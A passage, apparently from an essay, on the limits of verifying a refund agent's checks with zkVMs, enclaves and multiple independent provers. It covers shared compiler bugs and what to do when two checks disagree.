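Running Google's program in an ordinary enclave as well would probably have caught one of its two flaws, because the malformed input that exploited it relied on how the compiler had arranged the code for the zkVM's type of processor. The other flaw was a missing check in the source code, so an enclave running that source would have made the same error and attested to the result.

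Adding a second zkVM would leave the compiler as a shared weakness. *Proving the Wrong Program* reports 15 bugs in Rust's own compiler that produced wrong outputs on both SP1 and Jolt. For more independence, two teams would have to write the refund check separately, in different languages and with different compilers. They would still work from the same policy, and if the policy doesn't mention goodwill credits, both programs may ignore them.

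Two independent checks will sometimes disagree, often because one of them has an accidental bug. Chaliasos and colleagues note that a multi-prover system may then stop working until someone resolves the disagreement. For the refund agent, the safest rule would be to hold the payment, record both results and ask a person outside the two programming teams to decide. The auditor then has to trust that person too.
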